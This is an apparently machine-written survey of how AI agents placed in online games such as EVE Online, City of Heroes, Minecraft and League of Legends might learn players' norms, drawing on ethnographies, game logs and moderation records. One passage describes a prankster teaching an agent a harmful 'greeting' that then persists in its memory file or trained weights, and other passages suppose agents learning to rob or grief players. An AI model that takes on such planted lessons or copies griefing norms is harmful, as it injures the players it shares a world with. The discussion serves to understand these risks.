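# What AI agents learn about human norms from players in online worlds

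## Online worlds, norms, griefing and the agents that take part

An online world is a shared space on a computer network where many people act through characters. Unlike a single match of a multiplayer game, it carries on when a player leaves. CCP Games' *New Pilot FAQ*, a 2014 beginners' guide to the space game EVE Online, gives the example of a ship that stays in space after its pilot logs off, where other players can see it and possibly destroy it. People who share such a world for months or years, and keep property in it, come to expect things of one another. Since the 1990s programmers have also put software characters into these worlds, and some of those programs have changed their behaviour because of the players they met. Whether such a program picks up a community's cooperative habits or its nastier ones depends partly on the habits themselves and partly on how the program learns.

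The oldest online worlds consist of text. In LambdaMOO, players type what their characters say and do, and read descriptions of the rooms they walk through. LambdaMOO even developed its own legal system (Long, 2012, *The Prospect of Social Norms as a Governing Mechanism of Virtual Worlds*). Role-playing games such as World of Warcraft give players monsters to fight and characters to strengthen. The hardest monsters are nearly impossible to kill alone, so the design pushes players into teams. Sandbox games provide a setting and tools but let players set most of their own goals. In EVE Online, players mine, trade, spy, found corporations and go to war, all in one universe on one server. Social worlds such as Second Life have no contest, and people there build things from basic blocks, sell virtual goods and put on concerts. These categories overlap (EVE Online is also a role-playing game),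 but the kind of world affects what players will tolerate from each other.

### Norms, official rules and what the software permits

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and approve or enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which distinguishes empirical expectations, or beliefs about what other people do, from normative expectations, or beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. On Bicchieri's account, someone who follows a social norm prefers to conform on condition that they believe others conform and approve of conforming.

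Neither watching a group nor asking its members is a sure way to find out its norms. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but this is a common habit rather than a norm, because they would go on doing it if they learned that their neighbours had stopped. A norm can also exist when few people are seen following it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. An observer would have seen hardly any sharing, yet the norm of sharing explained the hunters' secrecy. Asking people can mislead because they misjudge each other's approval. In one study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

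*The Demarcation Problem in Multiplayer Games*, by Carter, Gibbs and Arnold, distinguishes norms from two other layers in online worlds. The first is what the software permits. In the shooting game Team Fortress 2, shots at teammates have no effect, so nobody needs a rule against them. The second is what the operator's terms or a server's written code officially forbids or requires. These official rules cover acts that are possible, such as stealing in World of Warcraft, and the operator can punish players who break them. Norms govern much of what remains. Long gives the example of a character with healing powers who joins a team. No official rule requires the healer to do nothing but heal, but one who starts swinging a sword can expect abuse from the other players.

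The layers can allow different things. EVE Online's software lets players swindle and rob each other, and its operator will not step in when they do. But EVE University, a group of players in the game, tells its members in *Tips for New Players* that they must be honest and keep their word. The software and the operator's rules would allow a member to sell a beginner a worthless ship at a high price, but the group would consider it a disgrace. The phrase "the norms of EVE Online" is therefore slightly careless, because norms belong to groups and one world can hold many groups.

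### Griefing, and the case of killing another player's character

Griefing means deliberately spoiling other players' enjoyment in ways their community does not accept as part of play. Both the intent and the breach of community norms are necessary. A chess player who deliberately spoils an opponent's enjoyment by taking their queen is not griefing, because both players accepted the risk of losing pieces.

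Lin and Sun (2005), in *The 'White-eyed' Player Culture*, studied griefing in Taiwan through interviews with 53 people about two role-playing games, Lineage and Ragnarok Online. The local word for a griefer translates as "white-eyed", someone whose eyes have no pupils and who looks without seeing. "Killing other players without a reason" came up eleven times in the interviews, and cheating people out of valuable equipment came up twelve times. These players did accept killing in its proper place, since one interviewee complained that griefers would not meet him for a legitimate fight in the "person-killing field". Lineage's software also penalizes characters who kill ordinary characters by turning them red, and anyone can then kill them without turning red themselves.

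In EVE Online, any player may attack any other, anywhere, according to the operator's FAQ. In the safer regions, software-controlled police hunt down and destroy anyone who attacks without just cause, but their role is to punish, and they may arrive too late to save the victim. The attacker has still broken none of the operator's rules. Losing a ship to the police is more a consequence of attacking than a judgment that the attack was wrong, so a newcomer who took every punishment as proof of wrongdoing would misunderstand the game.

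Even EVE Online has an exception, and it is hard to learn by watching. In June 2012 a senior game master, GM Homonoia (2012), in *CCP - Rookie System Rules Clarification*, told players that the company protected new players in a list of starter systems and that "anyone else is fair game". The company preferred that people leave beginners alone outside those systems too, but it would not ban players who attacked them there. A new character may belong to a real beginner or to a veteran who has just created it, and GM Homonoia explained that game masters could tell which but players could not. Several players protested that they could hardly respect a distinction they couldn't see. A recording of two such killings, with the same ships and weapons in the same place, might show no difference between them even if only one led to a ban.

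Players also disagree about where griefing begins. Lin and Sun found that when somebody on a Taiwanese bulletin board called an act "white-eyed", somebody else almost always replied that it was not. Some interviewees used bots, programs that play a character automatically, to raise their own characters' ranking but condemned other players for doing the same. Some griefers are proud of the name, form their own groups and maintain that there are rules for griefing well. One told the interviewers, "You pay to play with unintelligent artificial characters, I pay to play you." An agent could learn such a group's norms faithfully and still harm other players, so learning norms does not guarantee learning to cooperate.

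### What makes an agent embedded, and where its learning sits

An embedded agent is a program that takes part in an online world as a character among players and can change its behaviour because of them. A shopkeeper who repeats three lines of script doesn't qualify, because nothing players do will alter the script. Neither do EVE Online's police, who react to players but learn nothing from them. A program that reads chat to flag insults may learn a good deal, but it isn't an embedded agent because it has no character for players to befriend, rob or take revenge on.

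An agent can become good at a game without learning norms from other players. *Googles nye KI-agenter fullførte Minecraft på egen hånd* (Knudsen, October 2026) reported that Google's new AI agents had completed Minecraft on their own. A player can finish Minecraft in a world with nobody else in it, and an agent that does so has no other players to learn norms from. The same is true of an agent in an offline copy of EVE Online, where Google DeepMind plans to test its models, according to BlockchainGamer.biz's *Google DeepMind takes a minority stake in rebranded EVE dev Fenris Creations*.

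Once an agent does live among players, what it learns from them has to be stored somewhere, and there are three main places.

The deepest place an agent can store a norm is in its trained weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds. A change to the weights lasts until somebody trains the network again, and it reaches every copy of the agent on every server that runs the new version. The change is also hard to inspect, because no single number stands for "do not steal".

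A memory or statistics file is stored outside the network and lasts from one session to the next. It may hold notes about people and places, or plain counts. For example, Cobot, a software character in LambdaMOO, kept tallies of who did what to whom. Such a file is convenient because a person can open it, read it and delete a line.

The current conversation is the most short-lived of the three. A language model, a network that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue text, can process only a limited amount at a time, called its context window. What players say within that window can change what the model does next without changing its weights, which is called in-context adaptation. The term also covers notes from a memory file, which affect the model only after the program copies them into the window. Scarr (2026), in *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the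 Test*, relays Google DeepMind's explanation that its game-playing agent SIMA 2 has a fairly short memory of its interactions because a small window lets it respond quickly.

Suppose a prankster persuades an agent that pushing newcomers off cliffs is a friendly greeting. If the lesson exists only in the conversation, it affects only a few newcomers. If the agent writes it down, it keeps pushing newcomers off cliffs on that server until somebody finds the note. If the developers later train on the server's logs without checking them, the habit may spread to other servers.

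### The unlocked chest

Players on a Minecraft survival server share a world in which they gather food and materials, build shelters, and lose what they are carrying when they die, so they keep their valuables in chests. An agent exploring this world might find an unlocked chest that another player has filled with diamonds.

The software allows the agent to take everything. In the standard game a chest has no owner, and any character who can reach it can empty it. Some operators install software that locks chests, but this one has no lock. The server's written rules may forbid griefing without defining it, or ban wrecking buildings without mentioning chests. Even so, the player who comes back to an empty chest may call it theft, and the neighbours may agree.

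Players may also disagree about what it means to take items from an unlocked chest. The chest could be one that regulars keep stocked for newcomers, or it could belong to somebody who quit the game a year ago. On a raiding server, leaving a chest unlocked is the owner's mistake. The agent does the same thing in each case, so it cannot work out what its action means from the action alone. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies*, raise the same problem for an agent arriving in Second Life, where each society may have its own norms and newcomers get no list of them.

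The agent's most plentiful evidence is what other players do. It can watch people open chests and take the contents all day. Nearly all of them may be fetching their own iron, but an agent with no concept of ownership will see only that players take things from chests, and will copy them. Restraint is almost invisible, because forty people who pass a chest and leave it alone produce no event for the agent to record. As with the Ik hunters, the norm operates where there is least to observe.

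What players say is more direct evidence of what they approve of. A player may put up a sign over the chest inviting others to help themselves, or send an angry message asking who took the diamonds. But players often disagree about griefing, as they did on the Taiwanese bulletin boards, and they condemn others for things they do themselves. They can also lie to an agent for fun.

Agents can also learn norms from what gets punished. Savarimuthu and colleagues propose that an agent should watch for sanctions, such as a shout or a public shaming, and search the preceding events for the cause. If a norm forbids something, the cause is an act that the agent may have seen. If a norm requires something, the search is harder because the cause is an omission, such as a diner's failure to leave a tip. Theft from a chest is a forbidden act, but it can still be hard to link to a sanction. The owner may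 be asleep when it happens, so the shouting starts hours later and may be aimed at the wrong person or at nobody.

Long thinks online worlds generally have this weakness. The software gives players few ways to punish each other, and a culprit can return under another identity, so Long concludes that effective norms are unlikely to form there unless operators design for them. That seems too strong, since in Long's own example other players keep healers in line with nothing more than abuse. Still, weak enforcement leaves many breaches unpunished, and an agent that treats whatever goes unpunished as acceptable will learn to rob players while they are offline.

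The agent in front of the chest can therefore go by what others do, what they say, or what gets punished, and each may lead it to act differently. Which of these sources lead an agent to cooperate with the people around it, and which lead it to grief them?

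## What ethnographers found about players' norms

Ethnography is a method from anthropology in which researchers study a group by living in it. In an online world, the researcher makes a character, stays for a year or more, does what the other players do and writes down what happens. The researcher also interviews players and reads what they have written to learn some of what observation misses. Both observation and interviews can mislead, but a long-term resident can compare what players do with what they say. Researchers also break norms by mistake, and other players' reactions may be the first sign that a norm exists.

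The anthropologist Tom Boellstorff spent more than two years in Second Life as a character named Tom Bukowski, according to a University of Southampton summary of his book, *Coming of Age in Second Life*. In a passage quoted on the web page *ethnographia*, he describes using participant observation, interviews, focus groups and texts ranging from newsletters to blogs. He did all the fieldwork inside Second Life because he wanted to study the world in its own terms. Nardi's *My Life as a Night Elf Priest* draws on more than three years of taking part in World of Warcraft, partly as a member of a guild, a lasting club of players.

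Studies like these cover one place in depth, so it is hard to know how far their findings apply elsewhere. Savage Minds' *Ethnography of the Virtual* (2008), a review on an anthropology blog, raised this problem about Boellstorff's book. Boellstorff argued that any large-scale process important to Second Life would show up somewhere inside it, but the reviewer wasn't sure whether to believe that. Findings also go out of date. The review *Balancing Act* points out that the paperback appeared unchanged about four years after most of the research, and that the operator was updating Second Life even while Boellstorff studied it.

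The observer may also belong to one of the sides. Marcus Carter, who studies deceit in games, and two co-authors drew on 26 interviews with competitors, spectators and commentators for a study of EVE Online's tournaments. They acknowledge that the interviewees saw the interviewer as a member of TEST Alliance, a group that encourages scamming, spying and bribery. They argue that nobody can study the game's big alliances as a disinterested observer. People may talk more freely about scams with someone they think is a scammer too, but they may also be less willing to say how much they hated being scammed.

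### How newcomers learn to behave

T. L. Taylor studied the fantasy game EverQuest, where the manual and other official materials explain only the basics. New players are "socialized into the space", as Taylor puts it in a passage that Carter and colleagues quote, and they learn over time what makes a good EverQuest player. The game's design helps because advanced players need other people to progress, so someone who behaves badly for long runs out of people to play with. Taylor concludes that sustained bad behaviour does occur, but that it disadvantages the player and usually gets weeded out.

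David Myers, a communications scholar who played the superhero game City of Heroes for years, describes how experienced players privately invited beginners into groups because a task required a certain number of characters at the start. Once the task had begun, the experienced players removed these "fillers" without explanation. New players eventually learned to avoid groups of strangers and to join "supergroups", lasting clubs of up to 75 members whose leaders set rules and expelled people who broke them. An agent treated as a filler would record a friendly invitation followed by an unexplained removal, and it might spend a long time searching its own behavior for the cause.

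Players who are treated badly can also learn to treat others badly. A 2012 study by Ross and Weaver, cited by Carter and colleagues, found that victims of griefing were more likely than non-victims to grief others. Ross and Weaver point to observational learning, in which players form their expectations of a game from what they see others do. Human newcomers can therefore learn either cooperation or griefing, depending partly on whom they meet first and whether they will need those people again.

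Some groups make their norms easier to learn by writing them down. Ashley Brown studied a guild of erotic role-players in World of Warcraft that kept a list of forbidden themes. Its officers punished breaches with anything from a private talk to expulsion. Another World of Warcraft guild had the motto "offline life matters", and its norms helped members limit their hours. A newcomer could not have learned either guild's expectations from the operator's terms.

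Boellstorff observed that some people enter virtual worlds to be left alone. An agent that learned from Second Life's more sociable residents to greet everyone it passed would bother these people.

### Twixt plays by the rules

Myers also carried out the best-known experiment on players' norms. In 2006, City of Heroes introduced a combat zone called Recluse's Victory for its most advanced characters. Heroes and villains were supposed to fight over seven fortified platforms, and a side won by capturing six. Many players went there for other reasons. Some wanted to strengthen their characters, and a former villain player recalled in the forum thread *Regarding Twixt* that the zone was one of the fastest places to do so, with only occasional danger from heroes. Others wanted enjoyable fights, and player custom ruled out certain tactics that spoiled them.

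The most hated of these tactics was "droning". Each side had a safe area guarded by security drones, which instantly destroyed any enemy who came near and sent them back to the other end of the zone. Some heroes could pull an opponent to their side from a distance. If a hero did this to a villain while standing beside a drone, the drone would vaporize the villain on arrival. The software allowed this, but players had condemned it in a long series of forum discussions. They also objected to heroes who pulled villains into crowds of computer-controlled fighters.

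Myers modelled his play as the hero Twixt on the "breaching experiments" of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who broke everyday conventions to see how people would restore order. Unusually, Twixt broke the players' conventions by obeying the official rules. He played to win the zone and ignored any custom that got in the way.

By Myers's count, Twixt won the zone hundreds of times in about a year of play on three servers, while his opponents won it fewer than twenty times. He usually defeated ten to twenty villains a night and rarely died more than once or twice. Players petitioned the moderators to ban him. The moderators could punish obscene language, which broke the user agreement, but took no action over droning.

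The players then punished Twixt themselves. They first tried to persuade him to stop in the zone's public chat, then moved to the forums, where they called him ignorant, childish, unskilled and a griefer. About three months after he adopted his new tactics, he droned a respected member of his own supergroup who was playing a villain. The supergroup's leader expelled him in a short private message, and friends of several years never reconciled with him. For long stretches, players in the zone shared the aim of killing Twixt, and they ridiculed anyone who helped him. Some threatened real violence. According to The Escapist, some also tried to find and publish Myers's real name and address, and the game's publisher could not completely stop the abuse.

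Other players who often used the same teleporting power were also insulted and excluded, and they either changed their tactics or left the zone. This pressure worked on almost everyone except Twixt, which is another reason to doubt Long's pessimism about norms in online worlds.

Myers concluded that when a game's official rules threaten the social order, players ignore the rules and drive out whoever insists on them. He sympathized with the individual player, and *Self and selfishness in online social play* (Myers, 2007) had already argued that play is fundamentally selfish and that groups try to restrict it. Some players disagreed with his account. One contributor to the forum thread *'Twixt'?* argued that Twixt, Myers's character, was a griefer by Myers's own definition, because his tactics seemed designed to make people feel ineffectual. In another thread, *Myers (Twixt) Behavioral CoX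 Study*, Myers replied that droning was not representative of Twixt's play and that the critics had vastly distorted it.

A more serious weakness of the experiment is that Twixt taunted other players. The critical blog post *Transgressive Behavior* reproduces some of his chat, which includes "vengence weenie alert!" and many repetitions of "hoho". Players may have been punishing the gloating as well as the droning, and Myers's design cannot separate the two. The three servers were also not independent trials, because Twixt's reputation spread through their shared forums. Still, the moderators had accepted droning and a large part of the community had not, and they would have disagreed even if Twixt had been polite.

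An agent that read only the official rules would probably play much as Twixt did. It would correctly learn from the game's guide that the aim was to capture platforms. It would also find, correctly, that droning removed an opponent without any loss to the player who used it, and that moderators did not act on complaints. But it would not learn whether other players would tolerate the tactic.

Such an agent would also struggle to notice its error. Its count of captured platforms would keep rising while the number of players willing to team up with it fell. It could interpret the insults as the trash talk common in competitive sports, as Myers did with many of them. The abuse grew so heavy that Myers often had to switch off the chat, and then nobody could explain the norm to Twixt or make peace with him. One player wrote on the forum, "It's almost like he's an NPC", meaning a non-player character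 run by the software.

Relying only on what players said would have caused different mistakes. When Myers posted the game's combat log, several players listed in it denied having been defeated. Their anger was good evidence of what they disapproved of, but their accounts of events were much less reliable.

### EVE Online, where betrayal is part of play

In EVE Online, a newcomer is more likely to go wrong by trusting people. In an essay for the University of Sydney, Carter uses the term "treacherous play" for deceiving and betraying another player when the game's rules allow but don't require it, as when a productive member of an EVE corporation sells its military secrets to the enemy. In *Massively Multiplayer Dark Play*, Carter draws on interviews with 22 players to argue that theft and betrayal in EVE are a form of combat between players, in which the scammer tries to deceive the target,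 the target tries to detect the deception, and the better judge of people wins. On this account, an ordinary scam isn't griefing, because its purpose is profit rather than the victim's misery.

Interviews with EVE players tend to miss people who found the treachery unbearable and quit, but they can still show how those who stay come to accept it. In *EVE is Real*, Carter, Bergstrom and colleagues traced the part a slogan plays in this acceptance. When someone complains on the forums about being scammed, other players often reply "EVE is real", meaning that EVE has con artists just as the real world does. Newcomers who see such replies learn to expect treachery and to regard it as something they may do themselves. By the same comparison, players may not tamper with the software to become invincible, because nobody can hack the physical world to do so.

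Players also sometimes say "EVE is real" sarcastically, to tell a victim that it is only a game and that they should stop complaining. The slogan's other use dismisses the complaint for the opposite reason, and a program learning from forum posts would have trouble telling the two apart.

Some players also have more say than others in what counts as proper play. Carter and colleagues cite research on EVE's miners and manufacturers. These players produce most of the game's goods, but more warlike players look down on them. When players attacked the trading hub of Jita so heavily that it shut down, a developer wrote of watching "in awe" and did not mention the people who had come to trade. An agent that learned EVE's norms from its most celebrated stories would learn very little from the miners.

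Players tolerate scams without liking the people who commit them. PC Gamer's *EVE Online's biggest scammer tells us his secrets* describes scammers as "widely despised", even though the game's operator condones and sometimes celebrates scamming. Players can agree that a scam was within the rules and tell the victim to be more careful, but still think less of the scammer.

Players object much more strongly when cruelty is aimed at the person behind the character. In March 2014 a player's blog post, reprinted as EN24's *The Bonus Round* (2014), denounced another player known as Erotica 1. It began with "ISK doubling", in which a scammer promises to return twice as much ISK, the game's currency, as the victim sends. The blogger treated this as a standard scam. The outrage was about a recording of the "bonus round" that followed, which a candidate for the elected player council, also published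 by EN24 (2014), called one of the sickest mind games ever played on players. The candidate was appalled that some people defended it or blamed the victim.

That same week the operator, CCP, issued a statement agreed with the player council. According to the text in EN24's *Dev Post* (2014), CCP called the freedom to scam, spy and extort fundamental to EVE and promised never to change it. CCP also called real-life harassment "morally reprehensible" and threatened action against offenders' accounts, as Engadget reported. A program that tracked only transfers of money and ships would record the accepted scam but might miss what people condemned.

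Carter suggests in the Sydney essay that betraying close friends may be unethical even in a game built for treachery. *Is Betrayal in EVE Online Unethical?* (2018) goes further and argues that betraying a genuine friendship is wrong in any context. These are scholars' moral arguments, and EVE's players do not clearly share them. In the heist PC Gamer chose as the most classic in the game's history, a group spent over a year befriending an alliance leader before robbing her and killing her character.

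### Groups that grief have norms too

Some of the Taiwanese griefers whom Lin and Sun interviewed insisted that there were rules for griefing well. *Deception in Video Games* (2018) reports that griefers' attitudes to griefing were mostly positive or neutral, while its interviewees, most of them victims, associated griefing mainly with harassment. An agent that learned from griefers would get a very different idea of which acts deserve praise than one that learned from those interviewees.

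GoonSwarm, an alliance in EVE Online, shows how cooperation and hostility can go together. The game designer Raph Koster describes it as hating more or less everyone. His *The EVE upset* recounts how GoonSwarm pretended to recruit members of a larger alliance to scam them, and finally brought that alliance down through betrayal. EVE's players accept much of this as play, so GoonSwarm isn't a griefer group by the standards of its own world, although many of the same acts would count as griefing in World of Warcraft.

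The group made a practice of exploiting other people's trust, but its members looked after beginners. Kotaku Australia reports that its main corporation gave new players an unlimited supply of cheap warships so that they could join large battles for free. The corporation trusted veteran mentors with access to a hangar containing hundreds of these ships. One mentor, after exactly a year as a member in good standing, emptied the hangar and left for a competing alliance.

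GoonSwarm's members also had limits. When somebody scratched a physical monument to EVE's players in 2014, the alliance's leader called the vandalism "Shameful", according to PC Gamer's *Eve Online monument vandalized, CCP and police investigating*. The alliance had reportedly put a sticker on the same monument, but its supporters pointed out that a sticker comes off. PC Gamer's *How a scam in EVE Online turned into its greatest rescue mission* describes a notorious scammer from the alliance who infiltrated a corporation of brand-new players to rob it but ended up leading a rescue of new players.

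Myers noticed something similar among the people who copied Twixt. They usually had the backing of a larger group that also rejected the zone's cooperative customs, and Twixt was the only player Myers saw keep defying those customs alone. Persistent griefing may therefore involve a good deal of conformity. If an agent joined such a group, the members would teach it as any other guild would, with praise, correction and the threat of expulsion. It might learn to share its ships with beginners and to rob strangers, and both lessons would accurately reflect the group's norms.

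### Why these norms are hard to learn

Norms are local, sometimes specific to a single event. In City of Heroes, as many as 200 players would gather to fight a giant monster called the Hamidon. Myers found that they tolerated griefing there far more cheerfully than anywhere else, probably because one person could do little harm to so large a group. By contrast, in March 2006, World of Warcraft players attacked about 40 rivals who were holding a lakeside ceremony for a friend who had died in real life. *A Few Notes on Griefing and Morality* calls this a famously controversial instance of griefing. An agent might watch thousands of acceptable killings in that game without ever seeing a funeral, and so might not learn that attacking one is controversial.

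Norms also change while the software stays much the same. In 2012, a speaker at EVE's fan convention caused offence with remarks about a named player, and the operator, CCP, banned him from the game for 30 days. CCP's *The 2012 Alliance Panel at Fanfest* explained that a "frat house" style might have suited a younger and smaller EVE but was no longer appropriate. The player council later asked for a discussion of threats and harassment, and CCP Falcon's *Policy Update* (2018) announced the published policy that resulted. An agent trained on records from EVE's early years could learn to tolerate behaviour that the community and the operator no longer accept.

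At any given time, players may disagree about what the norm is. In the final of EVE's ninth Alliance Tournament, a team called Outbreak was winning easily when it changed tactics and let its opponent, Hydra, destroy its ships one by one. The two teams turned out to be affiliated and had fixed the match so that Hydra, the permanent alliance, would get the title. Carter and colleagues analysed all 225 comments on the official video. Defenders said that no rule forbade it and that spying and bribery were what EVE was about. Critics answered that skill and sportsmanship should decide a tournament, and one asked whether people would accept Germany giving up a World Cup match against Italy. The two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether to judge the match by the standards of EVE or of sport, so more footage would not have settled the dispute.

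CCP annulled the result and banned players from both teams. The stated offence was entering two teams and practising together, so the bans were not necessarily for throwing the match. An agent that saw only the bans could easily learn the wrong lesson from them. An agent that had studied the earlier tournaments would have found that spying and bribery went unpunished.

Many norms go unspoken until somebody breaks them. Players seldom announce that a funeral is off limits, or that a scammer who has taken everything should leave the victim alone, because they don't expect to have to. Garfinkel and Myers therefore broke norms on purpose to reveal them. Learning this way can do harm. Myers got a clear answer about droning, but Twixt lost his friends and his supergroup, and the villains had many evenings spoiled.

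## What game logs and moderation records show

Ethnographers can study a few groups in depth, but nobody can follow every player in a world of thousands. The operator's server has to process every trade, message and attack, and operators often store these events in a log. Many also keep moderation records, which contain players' reports, moderators' verdicts, and any resulting removals and penalties. A developer who wanted to train an agent on human behaviour would probably start with these logs and records, since they are far larger than any set of field notes. What the agent learned would depend on how much cooperation and hostility they contain, and on what they leave out.

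### Friendly and hostile acts in Pardus

In the futuristic online world of Pardus, players trade, make friends and enemies, and fight. Thurner, Szell and Sinatra (2012), in *Emergence of Good Conduct, Scaling and Zipf Laws in Human Behavioral Sequences*, analysed what players in one of its three universes did to each other over 1,238 days. They had unusually good access because Szell is an associate of the company that runs the game, as *Entropy and the Predictability of Online Life* (2013) discloses. They classed these actions as friendly: sending a private message, trading, marking someone as a friend, and removing an enemy mark. The hostile actions were attacking, placing a bounty on someone, marking someone as an enemy, and removing a friend mark.

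About 9.8% of the 6.76 million actions in the Pardus log were hostile. The share is this low because 5.6 million of the actions were messages, and the researchers counted every message as friendly because enemies hardly ever wrote to each other. Of the other actions, 57% were hostile, mainly because players attacked each other about 559,000 times and traded only about 393,000 times. A program that learned from the log without the messages would therefore be trained on more hostile actions than friendly ones.

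Neither percentage measures how often players broke a norm. The researchers describe a bounty as a punishment, so some of the "hostile" acts may have been the community's way of dealing with troublemakers. Attacks can also be part of a war that both sides accept, as they often are in EVE Online.

Hostile acts came in clusters. Thurner and colleagues looked at cases in which a player received an action and then performed one. Players did something hostile 2% of the time after receiving a friendly action and 27% of the time after receiving a hostile one. When the researchers shuffled the order of events at random, the figure was 10%. Hostility may have spread from player to player, but a war would produce the same pattern whoever started it. The figures also pool everyone a player dealt with, so they don't separate players who hit back at an attacker from players who attacked someone uninvolved.

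Players differed widely in how friendly they were. Those whose hostile acts outnumbered their friendly ones had shorter careers, averaging 2,528 actions against 3,909 for the rest. The researchers suggest that others hunted these players down, or that they quit out of loneliness or frustration. The researchers interpret the overall pattern as a society organizing itself towards good conduct.

That conclusion depends heavily on which players were kept in the data. Of 34,055 players, the researchers kept only the 1,758 with at least 1,000 recorded actions. This excludes anyone who gave up after a few bad days and any griefer the community quickly drove out. The log may therefore give a good picture of how established players treat each other but a poor one of how they treat newcomers, which a newly arrived agent would also need to know.

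### A world in its last days

Players in Pardus could expect to meet again and live with the consequences of what they did. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) examines players who had no such future, using the logs of an eleven-week test of ArcheAge, a medieval fantasy game. The test ended in February 2012, when the operator deleted every character and all their property. The logs contain 275 million records from 81,174 players.

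ArcheAge permits some killing between players, but it classes killing a character of one's own race as murder and penalizes it. Murders were most frequent relative to permitted kills at the start of the test. The researchers suspect that players were trying out the combat system and preying on unwary newcomers. Murders then became rarer, but began to rise again in the last third of the test as the penalties became less of a deterrent. Only 334 players committed a murder in the final two weeks. That is 0.4% of everyone who took part, and a higher share of those still playing, because many had left by then.

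The researchers also compared each player's last day with that player's earlier days to find actions that had become far more frequent. Killing other players ranked sixth among these actions for people who quit before the end and 48th for people who stayed. Those who stayed sent more mail, formed more parties and exchanged more items on their last day, and the tone of the group chat channels did not turn sadder. In both groups, people largely stopped completing quests and strengthening their characters.

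Kang and colleagues suggest that the players who stayed felt some loyalty to the game, while those who quit had lost that loyalty. The comparison can't establish this, because whatever made people quit may also have made them violent. This was also the fourth such test, so some players may have been through an ending before. Still, most players kept playing without killing anyone even though the penalties hardly mattered by then, which is evidence against the idea that only the fear of penalties keeps players from murdering each other.

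### Whether hostility spreads

The clusters in Pardus fit Ross and Weaver's finding about victims who become griefers. In *Viral Vitriol*, Shen and co-authors (2020) looked for contagion in the tank-battle game World of Tanks. In *Uncovering the Viral Nature of Toxicity in Competitive Online Video Games*, Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2024) describe that study's evidence as correlational and set out to measure cause and effect.

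When two teammates both start insulting people during a match, one may have led the other to do it. The same opponent may also have provoked them both, or they may be friends who play together because they enjoy insulting people. Even if one did influence the other, the influence may have gone both ways, and a correlation would combine the two effects.

Morrier and colleagues used records from Call of Duty: Warzone, a shooting game in which pairs or squads fight to be the last team standing. Its operator, Activision, where one of the three researchers works, uses software called ToxMod to detect harassment, hate speech and other abuse in voice chat. The records cover September and October 2023. For a pair of teammates j and k in a given match, the model is:

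Y_j = α_j + β × Y_k + ε_j

Y_j is 1 if ToxMod flagged player j at least once during the match and 0 otherwise, and Y_k is the same for teammate k. The term α_j is j's usual tendency to be toxic, and ε_j covers everything else that affected j in that match. The researchers wanted to know β, how much a toxic teammate raises the chance that j is toxic too.

They could not find β only by comparing matches with and without a toxic teammate, because the things in ε_j may also have affected k. They therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects k's behaviour but is otherwise unconnected to j's. Their instrument was how often k had been toxic in matches with other people. They used this history to predict how likely k was to be toxic in the present match, then checked whether j was toxic more often when that likelihood was higher.

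The cleanest result comes from pairs of strangers matched by the game's software. ToxMod flagged players in this group in only 0.102% of cases. A toxic teammate raised the probability of being flagged by 2.91 percentage points, and the reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.2 points. The researchers call toxicity viral because the increase is more than 28 times the average rate, but it is modest in absolute terms. By the same estimate, ToxMod would not flag about 97 out of 100 players with a toxic teammate.

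This design supports a causal claim, unlike the Pardus sequences and the World of Tanks correlations. It assumes that k's history with other people is unrelated to anything else affecting j in the match, which nobody can test directly. An update that put everyone in a bad mood for a week would violate this assumption. So would a tendency among toxic players to play selfishly, because j might then be reacting to the selfish play. On the other hand, some players had probably turned voice chat off, which would make the estimate too low.

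The study also does not show why players join in. They may take a teammate's insults as a sign that insults are normal, or they may be angry at being insulted. Only the first would mean they had learned a norm. Warzone is played in separate matches, and the players in a match may never meet again, so the effect could be different in a persistent world where players have reputations to protect.

### How the Tribunal judged players

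Game logs record what players did, and moderation records add someone's judgment of it. One of the largest sets of such judgments comes from League of Legends, a game usually played between two teams of five. In 2011 its operator, Riot Games, introduced the Tribunal, in which players judged other players.

*STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (Blackburn and Kwak, 2014) describes how Riot's Tribunal for League of Legends worked. After a match, players could report someone under one of ten headings, including verbal abuse and "intentional feeding", which means dying on purpose and so making the other team stronger. A single report had no effect. Once a player had collected hundreds of reports over dozens of matches, Riot picked up to five of the reported matches at random and combined them into a case. It removed the players' names and passed the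 case to experienced players, who could read the whole chat log, the scores and the reporters' comments. Riot limited how many cases these reviewers could judge in a day and set a minimum time for each, and reviewers could skip difficult cases.

*Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015) reports that roughly 100 to 150 reviewers voted on each case, and the majority decided. A player found guilty could be banned for a week, for a few months or permanently.

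In April 2013 Blackburn and Kwak collected all the available cases from North America, Western Europe and South Korea, about 1.46 million. Reviewers had voted to punish in about 84% of them. Blackburn and Kwak then trained a model to predict the verdicts from the players' performance, the reports and the chat. They write that it could distinguish guilty from innocent behaviour about 80% of the time, and about 88% of the time for players whom an overwhelming majority had judged innocent.

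The 80% figure matches the full model's area under the curve, which was 0.799. This means that if one punished case and one pardoned case are picked at random, the model will rate the punished one as more likely to be guilty about 80% of the time. It is not the share of verdicts the model gets right. A program that always answered "punish" would agree with about 84% of the verdicts but would never identify an innocent player.

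The most informative single feature was the emotional tone of the accused player's messages. Blackburn and Kwak calculated it by averaging scores for how pleasant each word is, on a scale from 1 to 9. Punished players averaged 5.73 and pardoned players 5.78, so tone alone could not settle many cases. The number of reports from teammates and the number of messages the accused had sent were also informative.

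Some of the useful features had little to do with misconduct. When the model had only performance data, it relied partly on how well the opposing team had played and how often the accused had died. An agent trained on these verdicts might learn that dying a lot is an offence. Riot also gave reviewers an accuracy score, presumably based on how often they agreed with the final verdict, which would have rewarded them for guessing how the majority would vote.

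### Site-wide and local norms

The Tribunal sorted behaviour into headings that Riot had chosen in advance. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) instead inferred norms from what moderators removed on the discussion site Reddit. Reddit isn't an online world, because people there do not act through characters, but like many worlds it contains numerous communities with their own moderators and rules.

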